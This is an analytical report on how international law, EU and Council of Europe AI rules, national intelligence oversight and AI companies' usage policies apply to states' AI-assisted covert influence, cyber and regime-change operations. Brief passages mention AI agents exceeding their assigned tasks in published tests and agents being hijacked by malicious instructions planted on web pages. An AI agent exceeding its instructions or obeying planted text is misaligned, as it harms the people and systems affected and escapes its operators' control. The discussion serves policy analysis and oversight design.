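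Two UN General Assembly declarations describe the rule in more detail. The Assembly cannot make binding law for states in this field, but its declarations can be evidence of customary law if states accept them as law. The *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970) carries considerable weight because states adopted it without a vote and the ICJ relied on it in *Nicaragua*. It forbids states to organise, finance or incite "subversive, terrorist or armed activities directed towards the violent overthrow" of another state's regime.

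In 1981 the UN General Assembly went much further, declaring that states must refrain from any attempt to destabilise another state or its institutions, and from hostile propaganda meant to interfere in another state's affairs. That would cover almost every AI-assisted influence campaign exposed so far. But the declaration passed by 120 votes to 22, with the United States and many of its allies against, so it is weak evidence of a rule that binds all states. It also gave states a right and duty to combat "false or distorted news" that could be interpreted as interference in other states' affairs or as harmful to peace and friendly relations. A government could easily use that provision to justify censorship.

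### What counts as coercion?

Governments agree that an invasion is coercive, but many covert operations involve no demand. Some states define coercion as overriding a government's will. The Netherlands defined it in 2019 as making a state do or refrain from something against its will, according to CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, part of an online legal handbook from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Under Germany's 2021 position, the foreign state's conduct must manifestly bend the target state's will.

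Other states think an act is coercive if it deprives a government of control over its choices. Australia took this broader view in its 2020 position, which CCDCOE also records. Britain adopted it in 2022, when Attorney General Suella Braverman argued in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a speech at the think tank Chatham House, that disruption could be coercive even if nobody could identify a particular decision the victim had been pushed into.

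If a foreign agency secretly disabled a country's bank-lending systems for a week and asked for nothing, the operation would probably be unlawful on the broader view, because the government would have lost control of part of its economy. On the narrower view it might not be, because the agency was not trying to get the government to make any particular decision.

The broader view suits covert action better, because a sponsor that wants to stay hidden can hardly issue demands. It would also be odd if threatening to disable the banks were unlawful but disabling them without warning were not. But the broader view is hard to limit, because sanctions, trade deals and public criticism also reduce a government's options, and few states want to outlaw them. Braverman proposed considering all the circumstances, including an operation's scale and effects, which leaves much to judgement. Dwyer and Martin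 (2022), in *A Frontier Without Direction?*, called the speech a missed opportunity to clarify the rule.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) does not settle the matter. In it, independent legal experts invited by the Tallinn centre explain how existing law applies to cyber operations, but it binds no government. Its definition of coercion refers both to depriving a state of its freedom of choice and to forcing it to act involuntarily, so either side can cite it.

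More than 100 states now have a published position on international law in cyberspace, either their own or a joint one from the European Union or the African Union, but they have not reached agreement on coercion. New Zealand's delegate told a United Nations debate on cyber law in 2026 that states agreed that coercive cyber operations broke the rule but had not settled when an operation becomes coercive (*Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, automatic transcript).

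### Sovereignty and spying

Copying a ministry's files does not coerce anyone, so if the intrusion is unlawful, it must break a rule that does not require coercion. The most likely one is sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and public functions. The ICJ applied sovereignty to physical intrusions in *Nicaragua*, when it considered the mines the United States laid in Nicaraguan ports. States disagree about whether sovereignty is also a separate rule against remote intrusions.

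The *Tallinn Manual* holds that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity, for instance by damaging equipment on its territory, or by interfering with an inherently governmental function, such as holding elections or collecting taxes. The Dutch government broadly endorses this rule in a statement that the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, but adds that the details are open to debate.

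Britain rejects the rule. Braverman argued that sovereignty is too general an idea to support a specific ban on cyber operations beyond the rule of non-intervention. The American position is less absolute. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on another state's territory did not automatically break international law, particularly if they had little or no effect there (quoted in Visek, 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*).

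*International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a study of UN cyber talks from 2021 to 2025, lists Austria, Brazil, France, Japan, Singapore and South Africa among the states that treat sovereignty as a binding rule. The talks did not reach consensus on this, and Israel warned against using them to settle the matter. Self-interest does not explain every state's position. Britain and France both have forces for offensive cyber operations, which gives them an interest in keeping their options open, but France treats sovereignty as a binding rule and Britain does not.

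The dispute affects espionage more than anything else. No general treaty bans spying in peacetime, and governments employ their own spies and punish foreign ones under domestic law. Braverman treated routine information-gathering as legitimate. The *Tallinn Manual* likewise concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method used may be unlawful. The 2024 common position of the African Union, which represents 55 states, is much stricter. It treats any unauthorised access to computer systems on another state's territory as unlawful.

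Under the African Union's view, the CIA broke international law when its hackers gathered intelligence for the raid on Caracas, and so did the Chinese group that used Claude to enter government networks, if it was working for the Chinese state. Under the American view, both operations may have been lawful if they only copied information. An American official who accepts that view can still object to Chinese spying, but can't consistently call it illegal.

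### Seizing a president

To capture Maduro, American forces bombed Venezuela's air defences and landed in its capital without permission. At a Security Council meeting two days later, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, called the raid a law-enforcement operation against indicted fugitives. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that it set a dangerous precedent. Brazil, China, Colombia and Russia condemned it, while Argentina supported it. France's foreign minister said that the raid breached the ban on using force, but the British government avoided saying whether it was legal.

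Many international lawyers thought the raid was plainly unlawful, including Marc Weller of Chatham House and Michael Schmitt, editor of the *Tallinn Manual*. An American indictment gives American officers no police powers in Caracas, and drug trafficking is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading of the Charter. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ said that a state which relies on a new exception might help to change customary law if other states share its view in principle. The condemnations of the raid make such a change unlikely here.

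An invitation from Venezuela's rightful government would have been a better defence. Washington had long refused to recognise Maduro as president and regarded an opposition candidate, Edmundo González, as the winner of the 2024 election. But González had never controlled the country, and states usually accept an invitation only from a government that controls its country. Washington also weakened any such argument by dealing with Maduro's vice-president afterwards.

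Maduro's status matters more to his trial than whether the raid was lawful. Serving heads of state are normally immune from prosecution in foreign courts, but American judges tend to follow their own government's view of who holds the office. American courts also generally try defendants regardless of how they were brought to the country. In 1992 the US Supreme Court allowed the trial of a Mexican doctor even though men working for American agents had kidnapped him. So even if the raid was unlawful, Maduro would not necessarily be released.

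### Calls for revolt

An AI-run campaign that urges people to overthrow their government by force is probably unlawful if a state is behind it. A government's survival is clearly a matter for its own country, and the 1970 declaration expressly covers incitement to violent overthrow. The main doubt is whether words alone can count as coercion. Broadcasters of radio propaganda have long called for revolts abroad, and states have seldom taken them to court.

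PRISONBREAK, the network that told Iranians to storm Evin prison during an Israeli air raid, is a particularly serious example because its posts accompanied the use of force. If an Israeli agency ran it, a court would probably judge the posts and the bombing together. The laws of war allow a state to spread propaganda among an enemy's population. Telling civilians that a recently bombed area is safe is much harder to justify, since armed forces must take care to spare civilians.

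Calls for peaceful strikes or for chanting from balconies are more contested. People can ignore them, and a government that loses support has not necessarily lost control of any decision. If Braverman is right that scale matters, thousands of AI agents might be coercive even though a few leaflets would not be. But according to CCDCOE, unlawful intervention also requires a causal link between the coercive act and an effect on the target's affairs. That link would be hard to prove for PRISONBREAK, because few Iranians seem to have responded to it.

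### False counts and truthful chatbots

Secretly changing the vote count to alter an election's result is clearly unlawful, whether a person or an AI agent does it. It makes a state install a government that its voters did not choose, so it is coercive on either view. Braverman gave it as an example of prohibited intervention, and Egan had said much the same in 2016. States that recognise a separate rule of sovereignty can add that counting votes is an inherently governmental function.

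International law is less clear on displaying a false election result without altering the count. During Ukraine's presidential election in May 2014, hackers planted software on the election commission's system that would have shown a far-right candidate winning. Technicians removed it shortly before the results were due to appear, but Russian television still reported the false result. Many states would consider breaking into the commission's system a violation of sovereignty. Whether a false display coerced anyone would depend on what it led officials to do.

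A chatbot that persuades foreign voters with true statements is the hardest case to call unlawful. Braverman said that all states may express views about other countries' political processes, and a voter who hears a good argument can still reject it. The same reasoning suggests that openly funding an opposition party's ordinary campaign is probably lawful under the non-intervention rule, although the target state may ban it under its own law. Paying a party to prepare a violent uprising would breach that rule, as the Contra case showed.

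The best objection to the truthful chatbot is that voters cannot properly judge its choice of facts when its sponsor is hidden. Some scholars therefore turn to self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political future, which might prohibit a secret foreign campaign even if nobody was coerced. Few governments have endorsed applying this right to propaganda. At the 2026 UN debate, Portugal defended freedom of expression across borders, including anonymous expression, while supporting action against state-sponsored disinformation.

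Strict truthfulness is also hard to guarantee, as the inaccurate claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments showed. Falsehood alone doesn't make persuasion coercive, but a false statement about where or when to vote might be coercive, because it can stop people from voting.

### Contractors, proxies and disobedient agents

A government has broken international law only if the conduct is legally its own. The usual guide is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely treat many of them as customary law. Four of them are particularly relevant to AI operations:

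| Article | When the state is responsible |
|---|---|
| 4 | One of its own organs, such as an army or intelligence service, acts |
| 5 | A company acts while exercising governmental powers that the law gives it |
| 7 | An organ or company covered by Articles 4 and 5 acts officially but exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions |
| 8 | A private person or group acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control |

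If UAE officials ran the campaign that profiled European legislators, as Anthropic believes, Article 4 would apply. A contractor such as the Istanbul company that targeted Malaysia would normally come under Article 8, so a victim would have to prove that a government had ordered or controlled the operation. Under the ICJ's test in *Nicaragua*, the state must have "effective control" of the particular conduct. The United States had paid, armed and trained the Contras, but the Court lacked the evidence to attribute their abuses to it.

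Washington was still responsible for its own acts, including producing a manual on psychological operations for the rebels. The Court found that the manual encouraged violations of humanitarian law. Similarly, a government that gives a militia an AI system to plan unlawful attacks could be responsible for supplying it, even if the militia chooses the targets. Braverman applied the ordinary rules to ransomware gangs, so hiring criminals does not protect a state that directs them.

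The articles do not mention software that acts against its instructions. The most sensible approach is to treat an AI agent as a tool of whoever runs it. If an intelligence officer launches an agent against a ministry and it breaks into a hospital instead, the state is responsible for the intrusion because its officer launched the agent. By analogy with Article 7, the state is responsible even if the officer had instructed the agent not to attack hospitals.

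Treating an AI agent like an independent contractor would give governments an excuse when it exceeds its instructions. Under Article 8, a state may escape responsibility when a private group clearly goes beyond the mission it was given. If the same rule applied to software, which has no legal existence apart from its operator, nobody would be responsible. A government would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the agent's behaviour, because AI agents have already gone beyond their tasks in published tests.

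Conduct attributable to a state does not necessarily break international law. Germany holds that a state breaches the non-intervention rule only if it intends to intervene in another's internal affairs, so an AI agent that entered a neutral country's tax system by mistake might not breach it. The intrusion could still violate that country's sovereignty, since many lawyers think such a violation requires no intent to intervene. Britain rejects sovereignty as a separate rule, so under its position a victim of accidental damage would have fewer legal grounds for complaint. Such mistakes will probably become more common as states run more agents, which makes the sovereignty dispute more important.

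### The UN's cyber norms

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. Under three of these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. The norms don't address propaganda. The one on critical infrastructure covers only activity that already violates international law, so it is still subject to the disputes over coercion and sovereignty.

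Gronke and Steinbrecher report that the 2015 experts also listed non-intervention, sovereign equality and the ban on force among the legal principles that apply. Later UN reports repeated these principles, and the working group that finished in 2025 agreed that an operation short of force may still be unlawful. Its final report mentions that large language models make malicious cyber activity easier. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, the EU and several developing countries wanted to give such threats priority, while the United States and Israel opposed discussing them in depth.

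The 2025 report led to a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in 2026. It has one working group for specific threats and another for helping states build expertise. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision, and it has no power to judge a particular operation. Delegates argued over whether to negotiate a new treaty. Venezuela's delegate, speaking months after the American raid, still said that existing international law does not apply automatically in cyberspace. That position makes it harder for Venezuela to bring a legal claim over the cyber operations that preceded the raid, though not over the raid itself.

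### Who can enforce the rules?

The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but each of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) can veto such a decision. In 1989 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a resolution deploring the American invasion of Panama. Russia vetoed one on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Council's January 2026 meeting on Venezuela ended without a resolution. The General Assembly can condemn an operation by majority vote, as it did over Panama, but it cannot force the government responsible to reverse it.

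The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, either in general or through a particular treaty. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that currently accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, and it does so with exceptions. The United States withdrew its acceptance after Nicaragua sued. It filed no written argument on the merits, and the Court decided the case anyway. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance with the judgment. It never paid compensation, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

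Victim states can also respond themselves, and may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or restricting trade where no treaty prevents it. If another state has broken international law, they may also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that are permitted to make that state stop or repair the harm. For instance, if a state disabled its neighbour's power grid, the neighbour could suspend a trade agreement between them. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force, and the victim should normally call on the other state to stop first.

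The victim also needs to know which state is responsible, because a countermeasure against an innocent state is itself unlawful. AI companies can sometimes help by reporting what an operator asked their models to do, but not if the operator ran an open-weight model privately. If the government waits for better proof, the election may be over or the coup may have succeeded before it responds.

Kiribati, a Pacific state of about 120,000 people, told the 2026 UN session that it could neither prevent nor answer a cyberattack by another state, and that international law was its only defence. One proposal is to let stronger countries take countermeasures on behalf of such states, which Estonia has supported and France has opposed. Braverman left the question open. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that states have no right to respond collectively with force to acts short of an armed attack, and it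 also rejected a suggested right to collective countermeasures against armed intervention. Letting powerful states act for weak ones could protect Kiribati, but it could also give a great power an excuse to destabilise its rivals.

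## Do AI laws and national oversight cover these operations?

AI laws mostly do not cover these operations. The two main European instruments exempt national security, and the international declarations on military AI concern weapons and the conduct of war. Usually only older laws on intelligence services and armed forces apply to a secret operation abroad, and these laws vary greatly between countries.

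### The European exemptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for other risky ones. Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it can also cover a contractor working for an intelligence service. The EU rewrote other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but left this exemption unchanged.

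*Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains why governments wanted the exemption. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and intelligence work has its own needs and national rules. For military uses, the drafters thought international law was the more suitable framework. That is reasonable for warfare, which detailed international law covers, but less convincing for covert influence, because governments disagree about what international law forbids there.

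The exemption may also be narrower than governments would like. According to the non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the EU's Court of Justice takes national security to mean protecting a state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. That clearly covers defending a country against foreign subversion, but an agency subverting another country would have to argue that this protected its own. The court has also held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* raises the possibility that a future ruling will bring the Act into line with that case law. The court could rule on an operation only if someone discovered it and brought a case.

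A company that sells to both civilian and military customers still has duties under the Act:

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to armies or intelligence services | No |
| It sells the same system to police forces and intelligence services | Yes, the company must comply, but the intelligence services may still use the system as they wish |
| An intelligence service adopts a civilian system | Not to that use |
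| A police force or aid agency borrows a military system | Yes, and the new user must make sure it complies |

A company could avoid the second situation by making a separate version for intelligence services. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* raises the question of who decides where civilian AI ends and military use begins. The exemption's scope is also uncertain because it mentions only "AI systems", whereas the Act's research exemption also mentions "AI models". On a literal reading, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market keeps its duties for the model even if an army builds a weapon that uses it.

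Private propagandists based in the EU have no automatic exemption. LKM, the French agency behind some 70 fake news sites, is established in the EU, so the Act can apply even to its articles meant for readers in Africa. The Act generally requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. It also bans purposely deceptive AI that distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, though it is uncertain whether a misleading political article would meet that test. If a European intelligence service had ordered LKM's articles, the exemption would probably have applied. The Istanbul company that targeted Malaysia seems to be outside the Act, because neither it nor its audience was in the EU.

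### A treaty that protects elections at home

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a government need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and "matters relating to national defence" are outside its scope (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention still covers dual-use systems when people use them for purposes other than national security or defence.

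A government that relies on the national-security exemption must still obey international law, including the non-intervention rule, and respect "its democratic institutions and processes". Because of the word "its", an intelligence service has to respect its own country's elections, but the convention gives other countries' elections no extra protection. Article 5 requires governments to take measures against using AI to undermine democratic institutions, but the exemption applies to that article too. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the convention was so "fraught with caveats" that she doubted it could be enforced effectively.

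The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Israel, but only the EU had ratified the convention. Russia, China, Iran and the UAE had not signed.

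Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, argue that some of the most consequential autonomous cyber capabilities may emerge in the area that EU law covers least. They also think European rules rely too much on checking products before sale, because an AI agent that passes a test may behave differently once it has new tools or reads a malicious instruction on a web page. They want continuous monitoring, records of what agents do, and ways to suspend them. They would also require political approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk deployments.

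Most of these proposals would protect European organisations from hostile or hijacked agents. Requiring political approval would do more to restrain Europe's own intelligence services. National security is the responsibility of member states, so the EU could not easily impose that requirement, and national parliaments would have to do it.

### Declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. Endorsing states promise to review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems properly, and be able to switch off any that act in unintended ways. The declaration defines military AI broadly enough to include the analysis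 of intelligence, so its principles would apply to Maven. But it is not binding and contains no rule on covert influence or subversion. It also applies to armed forces, so it leaves out most of what a civilian agency such as the CIA does.

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 states endorsed, including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The commitments mainly concern human responsibility for the use of force, legal reviews, testing and training.

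The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life and asked governments for their views. A second resolution, in 2025, arranged informal talks in Geneva. Other resolutions deal with autonomous weapons.

None of these initiatives sets a rule against secretly influencing or overthrowing a foreign government, probably in part because the diplomats involved work on arms control and the laws of war, and few governments want to negotiate over what their spies do. If an army used AI agents for an influence campaign, the reminder that international law applies would be relevant but would not settle whether the campaign was coercive.

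### Presidential findings

The United States has some of the most detailed public rules on covert action. The main statute, 50 U.S.C. 3093, doesn't mention AI, but it applies whatever tools an agency uses. It took its present form in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted some of the profits to the Contra rebels.

The president must approve each covert action in a "finding", which states that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding must be in writing, although in an emergency the president can decide first and sign within 48 hours. It must name the agencies involved, and it cannot approve something that has already happened, as President Ronald Reagan tried to do in 1985. It also cannot authorise a violation of the Constitution or an American statute. That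 restriction does not mention international law, so a president could comply with the covert action law while ordering an operation that breaks the non-intervention rule.

The president must normally report a finding to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may limit the report to eight congressional leaders. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Reagan withheld a 1986 finding on the Iranian arms sales for about ten months, until the press exposed the sales.

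The committees cannot veto an operation, but Congress can refuse to fund it. In December 1982 it barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The ban depended on officials being honest about their aims, and the Reagan administration kept supporting the Contras, saying that it wanted to stop weapons reaching rebels in El Salvador. After Congress imposed a much stricter ban in 1984, White House staff raised money for the Contras from foreign governments and private donors.

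The 1991 law also forbids covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". AI could make such influence harder to avoid. If the CIA filled fake news sites with stories about a foreign president, chatbots might repeat them to American voters. But the ban depends on intent, so accidental influence would not violate it.

### The military route

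The rules are much looser when the military does the same work. A 2018 defence law classified clandestine military cyber operations as "traditional military activities", which are exempt from the covert action statute. This applies even if the United States intends to hide its role and no war is under way. A 2019 law did the same for clandestine military operations "in the information environment", which include influence campaigns.

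| Operation | Who approves it | When Congress hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA secretly disables a ministry's computers | The president, in a finding | Normally before it starts |
| The military does the same | The president or the defence secretary, who can delegate some decisions | Within 48 hours afterwards, if the operation counts as sensitive |
| The military runs a secret influence campaign | The defence secretary or a subordinate | At a quarterly briefing, if not earlier |

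The military reports to the defence committees instead of the intelligence committees. Supporters of the 2018 law had a reasonable case, because government lawyers had argued for years over whether hidden cyber operations outside war zones were covert action, and the delays made it harder to respond to Russia and other attackers. During the 2018 midterm elections, according to The Washington Post, US Cyber Command cut off the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that had run fake American accounts in 2016. But the law can also cover an attack that weakens a foreign government, if the attack is part of a plan the president or the defence secretary has approved.

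American rules on national-security AI do little to restrain these operations. In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued a memorandum with a framework whose list of prohibited uses includes removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but not foreign propaganda, sabotage or help with a coup. The framework lets agencies circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI, like the one Michael Ellis of the CIA boasted about, if they warn readers. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum and ordered a review of everything that had followed from that order. He had not publicly revoked the memorandum itself by early 2026, and it is unclear how far agencies still follow it.

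The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review some of them before development and again before use, but it expressly excludes cyber capabilities. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 promotes AI agents as a way to expand network defence and the disruption of adversaries.

### Oversight in other countries

Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows ministers to authorise acts abroad that might otherwise expose intelligence officers to prosecution or lawsuits at home. An authorisation from a minister lasts six months and can cover a class of acts. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews these authorisations. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee generally examines operations only after they have ended. Britain's system therefore involves a judge, unlike American covert action law,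 but doesn't require ministers to tell legislators in advance. Britain's National Cyber Force, which combines military and intelligence staff, said in 2023 that it follows a "doctrine of cognitive effect". This means using covert cyber operations to change how adversaries think and behave, for instance by making them distrust their own information.

Germany has been more restrictive. By law, its foreign intelligence service, the BND, collects and analyses information and has no general power to sabotage foreign governments. German media reported in December 2025 that the chancellor's office had drafted a law to allow sabotage in specially declared situations, if a parliamentary committee agreed. Requiring the committee's consent would be stricter than the American system, in which the president only has to notify legislators.

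Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, has no statute of its own and answers to the prime minister. A subcommittee of the Israeli parliament supervises it in secret. If an Israeli agency ran PRISONBREAK, the public cannot know who approved the posts that directed Iranians towards Evin prison, or whether any legislator knew about them.

Russia's 1996 law on foreign intelligence puts the intelligence services under the president's direction. Parliament has some formal supervisory powers, but there is no public sign that it has ever stopped an operation. In China, a 2017 law requires citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work, and the Communist Party controls the services, with no independent legislature or court to check them. Neither government publishes how it approves operations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it controls them tightly.

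China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert the Chinese state. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not stop an intelligence agency from using its own model to incite subversion abroad. Two rules in democracies also protect domestic politics but not foreign voters. The American statute bans covert influence on American opinion, and the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, must ensure that the agency does nothing to help a British political party.

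### Could overseers keep up with AI?

Governments have good reasons for limiting who knows about an operation. A leak can get an informant killed, and a target that learns of a cyber operation may be able to fix the flaw within hours. After the raid on Caracas, Trump said he had not told Congress beforehand because it tended to leak. The raid was not covert, so the dispute over it was about the president's power to use force. Later that month the Senate narrowly blocked a resolution to restrict further military action in Venezuela.

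The argument that congressional oversight causes leaks is weaker than it sounds, because American newspapers reported on preparations for the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, about fifteen years before Congress had intelligence committees. The covert action statute also already lets the president approve an urgent operation before signing a finding, and limit notice to eight members of Congress.

AI may create a more serious problem for oversight, because the number of operations could grow much faster than the number of reviewers. A shortage of skilled operators often limits cyber operations today, according to an article in Just Security, but Csernatoni and Pawlak write that one person could run hundreds or thousands of AI agents. If a reviewer needed a day per operation and worked 220 days a year, a unit that started 20 operations a day would create a year's work for that reviewer in 11 days.

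Congress might not notice the increase, because one finding can cover a whole campaign. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that a secret order Trump signed in 2018 let the CIA choose cyber targets more freely, without White House approval for each operation, and that the agency then carried out at least a dozen operations. AI agents could carry out thousands under a similar order. The statute requires the president to report any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding, such as one that puts lives at risk or could seriously damage diplomatic relations, but a thousand small intrusions could together paralyse a government even if none of them met that test.

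Automation could also remove potential whistleblowers. The Senate set up the Church Committee after the journalist Seymour Hersh, using sources inside the government, revealed in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans. An operation run mostly by AI agents would have few such sources.

Each finding could limit the number of targets and expire after a few months, which would help overseers keep control. Agencies could also be required to report the total number of intrusions as well as the largest ones. AI agents can record every command they give, so overseers would have a fuller account than officers could give from memory, and the committees could use AI to search it. They would still depend on the agencies to hand over complete records. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that CIA officers had improperly accessed the computer files Senate investigators were using to study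 the agency's torture of prisoners.

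## Can AI companies stop governments from using their models this way?

A company that supplies an AI model to an intelligence service may learn of an operation before any legislator does, and could refuse to take part. AI companies have cut off several foreign governments' operations, at least for a time. They have much less power over their own government, and almost none over a state that runs a model on its own computers.

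### What a supplier can do

A supplier has five main ways to restrain a customer:

- Its usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model.
- A contract can tighten or relax those rules for one customer, and lets the company end the deal if the customer breaks them.
- Training can teach the model to refuse certain requests.
- Monitoring software and human investigators look for misuse, and the company can then ban the account.
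- Running the model on its own servers lets the company watch, update or switch off the service.

A policy or contract achieves little if nobody notices a breach, and monitoring works only where the company can see what the customer is doing. A refusal trained into the model still applies wherever the model is deployed, even on a military network with no outside connection, but the model has to detect misuse from the conversation alone.

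### Public rules and private exceptions

| Company | Public rule on influence operations | Public rule on cyberattacks | Terms for the US military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fake personas or hidden sponsors | No intrusion without the system owner's permission | Negotiated limits; refused "all lawful purposes" |
| OpenAI | No election interference, foreign or domestic, and no impersonation | No "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | "All lawful purposes", with some limits |
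| Google | No deception about democratic processes | No malware, phishing or disruption of services | Reportedly "any lawful government purpose" |
| xAI | General duty to obey the law and do no harm | The same general duty | Reportedly similar to Google's |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules. It bars users from hiding who is sponsoring content meant to influence the public or officials, and from planting misleading websites for chatbots to draw on. These rules would exclude nearly every covert influence campaign exposed so far, whoever ran it. However, Anthropic can agree different terms with a government if it judges that the contract and safeguards limit the harm well enough.

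Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, online in late 2025, said a selected agency might be allowed to use its models for purposes such as foreign intelligence analysis. The bans on disinformation campaigns, the use of weapons and "malicious cyber operations" would remain. Yet within months the American military was using Claude in its war on Iran, through a targeting programme. Either Anthropic had agreed to broader terms than the page described, or it did not count summarising reports and drafting plans as using a weapon. The word "malicious" is also open to interpretation, because few governments would apply it to their own hacking.

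OpenAI's rules changed on 20 November 2026. Its *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using its models for intelligence or national security without the company's approval, and OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case. In principles published in July, OpenAI ruled out mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgement, and help with war crimes or with evading legal oversight. The principles do not categorically exclude intelligence or offensive military operations. They also don't mention overthrowing a foreign government, although a strict reader could argue that an unlawful intervention evades a legal obligation.

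Google's December 2024 public policy on generative AI allows exceptions where the company thinks the public benefit outweighs the harm. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses require customers to follow its acceptable use policy, and xAI attaches the same policy to its terms for American government buyers. The 2025 version of that policy mostly told users to obey the law, do no harm and respect the company's guardrails. A classified contract could replace any of these public rules without outsiders knowing.

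### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

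Neither limit concerned foreign regime change. An American agency could have used Claude to profile every officer in a foreign army, or to write propaganda for a coup, without breaching either. Other terms in Anthropic's contracts may have forbidden the propaganda, but the contracts are not public. AI Spectrum India reports that Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons.

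The negotiations failed, and on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude, and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company.

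Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views, and pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using the supposedly dangerous product for up to six months. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

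The two courts ruled on separate designations and reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic afterwards, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Lin's decision did not free Anthropic from the designation upheld in Washington.

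Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, apparently because she thought Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Clearinghouse summary states that she argued it did, but that would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary probably left out the word "not".

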